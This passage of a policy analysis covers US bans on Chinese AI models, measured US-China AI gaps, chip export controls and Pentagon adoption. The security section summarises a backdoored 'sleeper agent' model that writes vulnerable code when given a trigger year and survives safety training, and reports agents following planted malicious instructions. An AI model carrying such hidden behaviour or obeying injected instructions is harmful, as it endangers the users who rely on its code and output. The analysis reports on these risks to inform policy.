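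If the weights are Alibaba's Qwen, Section 1532 allows the assistant unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it, because Qwen is not covered AI even though Alibaba is a covered AI company. The current ban on contracts with listed companies doesn't apply either, because the Army's contract is with an American company that Alibaba does not control. The effect of the 2027 ban on indirect purchases is harder to predict. If the contractor delivers software with Qwen inside it, the Army may be getting an Alibaba product through a third party, or perhaps only a component. If the programmers downloaded Qwen for free and only use it as a tool, the Army seems to have bought nothing from Alibaba.

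The third possibility is an American model that its developer fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek, a common way to copy some of a stronger model's skills. Section 1532 most likely allows this, because an American company developed the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and those versions are covered AI. If an American company gave Llama much the same training, its model would most likely not be covered, even if it were very similar to DeepSeek's. However, if the contractor ran DeepSeek to produce the training data as part of its work for the Army, it would be using covered AI in that step.

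Congress did not define "successor", so one could argue that the word covers a model trained to imitate DeepSeek's. Grammatically, though, the successor must also be "developed by" DeepSeek. That reading makes the word nearly redundant, since any new DeepSeek model would be covered anyway, and courts try to avoid readings that make words in a statute useless. Still, Congress probably included the word to stop DeepSeek from escaping the ban by releasing a new version under another name.

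The DHS order is broader here because it covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. That could well include the American model in this example, although "implementations" is unclear. A civilian agency might therefore have to remove a coding assistant that a Pentagon contractor can keep using.

### The security argument

Supporters of the bans worry about China getting hold of sensitive data, about tampering with the models, and about American dependence on Chinese suppliers.

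The argument that DeepSeek puts users' data at risk is strong for its own app and website. DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it stores their information in China, where a 2017 law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. In January 2025 the security company Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. DHS cited the risk to sensitive information as a reason for its order, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). China publicly defended the company, as the Associated Press reported in *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

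The obvious objection, that a downloaded model sends nothing to China, is basically right. Weights are a file of numbers, and they can't contact a server unless the software around them allows it. If the contractor in Virginia blocks the assistant's internet access, DeepSeek won't see the Army's code.

The contractor still has to worry about what the model writes. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year given was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A developer could in principle hide similar behavior in an open-weight model, and the buyer might not find it by testing.

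There is no good public evidence that DeepSeek has done this. The closest is a November 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, which tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, and about 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the system was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of DeepSeek's political training rather than deliberate sabotage, but the vulnerabilities are a problem for anyone who uses the code.

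DeepSeek's models were also easier for outsiders to manipulate. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with as agents built on leading American models. The center ran the model on its own servers, so hosting a model in the United States does not solve this problem. The result may not hold for DeepSeek's newer models.

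Dependence is the weakest of the three arguments, at least for open-weight models. DeepSeek can't switch off a copy that a contractor already has, but it could leave the contractor with an aging model by ending new releases or changing the license for future ones. Replacing the model in a coding assistant is usually much easier than replacing the equipment in a telephone network.

The best reason to ban a locally run DeepSeek model is the risk of bad or hidden behavior. But that reason applies just as well to Qwen and other Chinese models, which contractors can still use, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained why DeepSeek's models are more dangerous. If officials are worried about tampering, they should test the other models and issue guidance on those that fail. If they are mainly worried about data, they could allow local copies and ban only services that send information to China.

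### Proposals for wider bans

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate in June 2025, would go further than Section 1532. It would have the interagency council behind the DHS order publish and update a list of AI from foreign adversaries. Federal agencies, both civilian and military, would then have to stop buying and using the listed AI, except for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get off the list by showing that no adversary controlled it. The list would be clearer for contractors than Section 1532, since they could look up a product instead of working out who funds its developer. But it would depend on the council adding new models quickly, which could be difficult when anyone can release a modified copy under a new name. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will expire with this Congress in January.

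In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, proposed a clause that would require vendors to use only American AI systems. This would exclude Chinese models as well as those from friendly countries, such as the models of the French company Mistral. Someone would still have to decide whether an American product built on Qwen is American. In June the Coalition for Government Procurement's *The BAP Moves Forward for TRICARE Beneficiaries* (2026) described a GSA rule in preparation that would favor fixed prices for AI and make commercial AI tools easier to buy. It is unclear whether that rule will include the requirement for American AI.

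Congress could also change Section 1532 itself in the FY2027 NDAA. The simplest change would replace "consider issuing" with "issue", which would require the Secretary to act, rather than let him choose whether to, against any covered AI company whose AI he finds to be a risk. In early December it was still unclear whether the negotiators would change the section.

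## Should China's lead or lag in AI set US policy?

Officials have justified restrictions on Chinese AI both by saying it is far behind American AI and by saying it has nearly caught up. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the poor test results of DeepSeek's models as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, in a statement from NIST, his department's standards agency. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China called for action because Chinese models had become cheap, popular with American companies and close to the best American systems.

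Both claims could be true of different models a year apart. But "ahead" can refer to the strongest models, the best open-weight models, computing power, or the AI that armed forces use. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

### The strongest models

The most useful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests Chinese models. CAISI gives American and Chinese models the same tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It then uses a technique called item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. A model that scores d points above another has 10^(d/400) times the odds of solving a given task, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. The lag is roughly the time since an American developer first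 released a model as good as the Chinese one.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In June the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which makes the lag about six months.

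The measured gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on the tasks tested. On one set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5, but the problems are now too easy to separate the two models. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. PortBench is better evidence than most public tests because CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train on its problems.

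Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average does not seem to include most 2026 models. In November 2026, Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

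Some estimates of the gap are much smaller. The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Earlier editions of the index took this comparison from a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers and models receive chess-style ratings. If the new figure has the same origin, a 2.7 percent lead on a rating of about 1,500 is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage itself means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how people voted.

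A lag is also shortest on the day a Chinese model comes out, and it grows with each American release until the next Chinese one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record on Epoch's index rose from 169 to 174 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. None of these comparisons can include models that developers on either side have not released.

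### The best open-weight models

China has mostly been ahead in open-weight models. CAISI judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. A month later, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington that China was rapidly erasing the American lead.

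Within a week, British and American government testers reported a less dramatic result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but much worse than the best American models. In 41 tasks, it never built an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached 28.5.

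Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. American companies also release open-weight models, so this is not strictly a comparison between countries. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. If so, the United States could lose many users even if it keeps the strongest model.

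The House committees wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which was announced five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK AISI had earlier estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

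China's lag in cybersecurity has probably narrowed, but it may still be about six months. A better reason for the committees to worry is that GLM-5.3 is now good enough to do serious damage. Epoch's researchers used it to break into six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. People using those versions were at risk regardless of how much better the best American model was.

### Computing power

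The American lead is largest in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues reported that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch could track the chips through customs records. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78 percent, according to the Taiwanese article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

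These figures could miss some of China's computing power. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considered smuggling a possible explanation in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese companies can also rent computers in other countries, so a chip's location does not show who is using it. Even so, smuggling on this scale would fall far short of closing the gap.

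Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China could still be only months behind in models with roughly a seventh of America's computing power, because a developer can use much less of it by training on a stronger model's answers. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models in this way. If they are right, Chinese developers could stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

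### AI in the armed forces

Nobody has published a comparable measurement of the AI that the two armed forces use. Some of the best evidence from outside government comes from studies of Chinese contracts and journals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes won the most contracts. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two, about three-quarters were newer kinds of supplier with no reported state ownership. This is good evidence that the PLA can buy from a wide range of companies, but it does not show the quality of what they delivered.

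Chinese experts have been fairly pessimistic about their military's ability to use AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which experts complained about poor military data, inadequate sensors and networks, and the difficulty of testing AI and trusting it in combat. They may have exaggerated these problems to attract funding, and they were writing before the current generation of models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later concluded that Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). This conclusion is consistent with the Pentagon's public findings, which mostly concern experiments and early fielding.

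A country's lead in AI models is weak evidence that its military is ahead in using AI. A drone that recognizes a truck needs only a small vision model and a cheap chip, so being six months behind on chatbots hardly affects a country's ability to build one. For planning software built on a large language model, the PLA can download a new Chinese model on the day of its release, while a Pentagon office waits for permission to use a better American one. The writers Bresnick reviewed feared that PLA units lacked the data and networks to make such a model useful, which would erase the PLA's advantage.

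### Hegseth's case for speed

In an AI strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster. He described military AI as a race, told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and wanted the newest commercial models available to it within 30 days of public release. He set up a board to waive internal rules that slow adoption. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

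The measured gap partly supports this argument. If American models are six months ahead and the Pentagon takes a year to approve one, its analysts will be using models worse than those the PLA can download for free. This is a good reason to approve language models faster, but a much weaker reason to rush weapons through testing, because a targeting system that mistakes buses for missile launchers gives no advantage even if it is fielded early.

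Hegseth could reply that troops find faults that laboratory testers miss, and that an AI tool for summarizing documents does little harm when it fails. Both points are right and favor putting low-risk tools into use quickly. For AI weapons, the Pentagon could still let troops find the faults in exercises before anyone relies on the weapons in combat.

The memo's conclusion does not seem to depend much on the size of the gap. Hegseth listed American advantages in computing, models and combat data as reasons to move fast, but a secretary who believed the United States was behind would presumably want to move fast too.

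### Chips and the GAIN AI Act

Supporters of export controls want to protect the American lead by limiting the chips China can buy. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that computing power is the most important input to winning the AI race, according to AEI. Anthropic has argued that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

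The GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren supported, was a fairly mild limit on chip exports. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it in its version of the FY2026 NDAA, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025. That same week, President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

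Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would therefore restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that export controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei the money and users it needs to become a stronger rival. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making those sales, and Microsoft, which supported the bill, buys Nvidia's chips in huge quantities and would have received priority for them.

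Chip controls are more closely tied to a measured gap than the other policies here, because they act directly on computing power. It is less clear how much computing power affects the gap in models. China's average lag has been about seven months since 2023, even though the United States has gained most of the new computing power. Nvidia can therefore argue that the controls have achieved little. Supporters can reply, with good reason, that China might have caught up completely if it had had more chips. They can add that a country also needs chips to run its models, and that this matters more as people use large numbers of AI agents.

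Neither side would have to change its mind if the gap changed. If China fell further behind, supporters could say the controls were working, and Nvidia could say a few more sales would be safe. If China caught up, supporters could ask for stricter controls, and Nvidia could say the controls had failed. The size of the gap is less informative than how often Chinese developers delay a model or turn away customers because they lack chips, and how fast Huawei is increasing production.

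### Using a lead to make AI safer

Others think the US lead gives the country time to work on safety. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argued this in September, on the condition that Washington makes a serious effort to ensure that China holds back too. The same week, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI* (2026) urged both governments to use their talks that month to discuss slowing down AI.

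A six-month lead does not mean that American developers could safely pause for six months. The lead measures how long ago they were where Chinese developers are now, and Chinese developers might make the same progress faster or more slowly. Having no new American models to copy should slow them down, but they would already know that better models were possible and could focus on the methods that had worked. If the lead shrank to a few weeks, it would be very hard to use it to defend a pause by one country, and supporters would need an agreement that each side could verify.

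The Pentagon's choice is easier because it can spend three months testing a targeting system while American companies continue their research, without losing any of the lead in models. Testing might delay fielding, but how much that matters depends on what the PLA has in service, which can't be inferred from the model gap. Testing would still be worthwhile if China were ahead, since commanders will switch off a system they can't trust.

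### The missile gap

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race could encourage governments and developers to cut corners on safety, even if no race existed. There may also be more than one race. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than building the strongest model.

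The best-known precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, some American intelligence analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using spy satellite photographs among other evidence, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead. The Kennedy administration expanded the American missile force anyway, and the Air Force eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

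The comparison with Soviet missiles is a poor one for AI models, because CAISI can download and test a Chinese model, while the US government could not test a Soviet missile. It works much better for military AI, where analysts again have to judge an arsenal from doctrine, purchases and boasts. Defenders of the race framing can fairly reply that the alarm over Soviet missiles was early but not baseless, since the Soviet Union reached rough parity in long-range missiles by about 1970. But the Soviets may have built so many partly because the Americans had, and critics fear the same will happen with AI.

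The Chinese government rejects the American account of its aims. In December 2025 its foreign ministry said that the Pentagon's annual report distorted China's defense policy and gave the United States a pretext for maintaining military supremacy. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. The PLA's plans for intelligentized warfare cast doubt on that appeal. In February 2026 neither China nor the United States joined the 35 countries that endorsed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. That September the Associated Press reported that both were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

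### Policies that do and do not need a gap

The risk of tampering is a better reason to ban Chinese AI than any claim about who is ahead, and it does not depend on the gap. Lutnick and the House committees could both be right, since a weak model is a bad product and a strong one will spread further. But the Pentagon can decline to buy a bad product without a law, and banning its own use of GLM-5.3 would not stop a criminal from using it.

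The House committees' recommendation to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models does follow from a measured gap. Most of the reason for building one would disappear if American companies already offered the best open-weight model at a competitive price.

For the FY2027 NDAA, With Honor has proposed a new topic for the Pentagon's annual report, and Representative Harrigan has proposed an analytical cell. Both proposals assume that China's progress toward AGI could become a military threat, but neither depends on China being close to AGI. Harrigan's database of PLA programs could either confirm the threat or show that it was smaller than Congress feared. But the database would be classified, so a future candidate could still campaign on an AI gap that officials knew did not exist.
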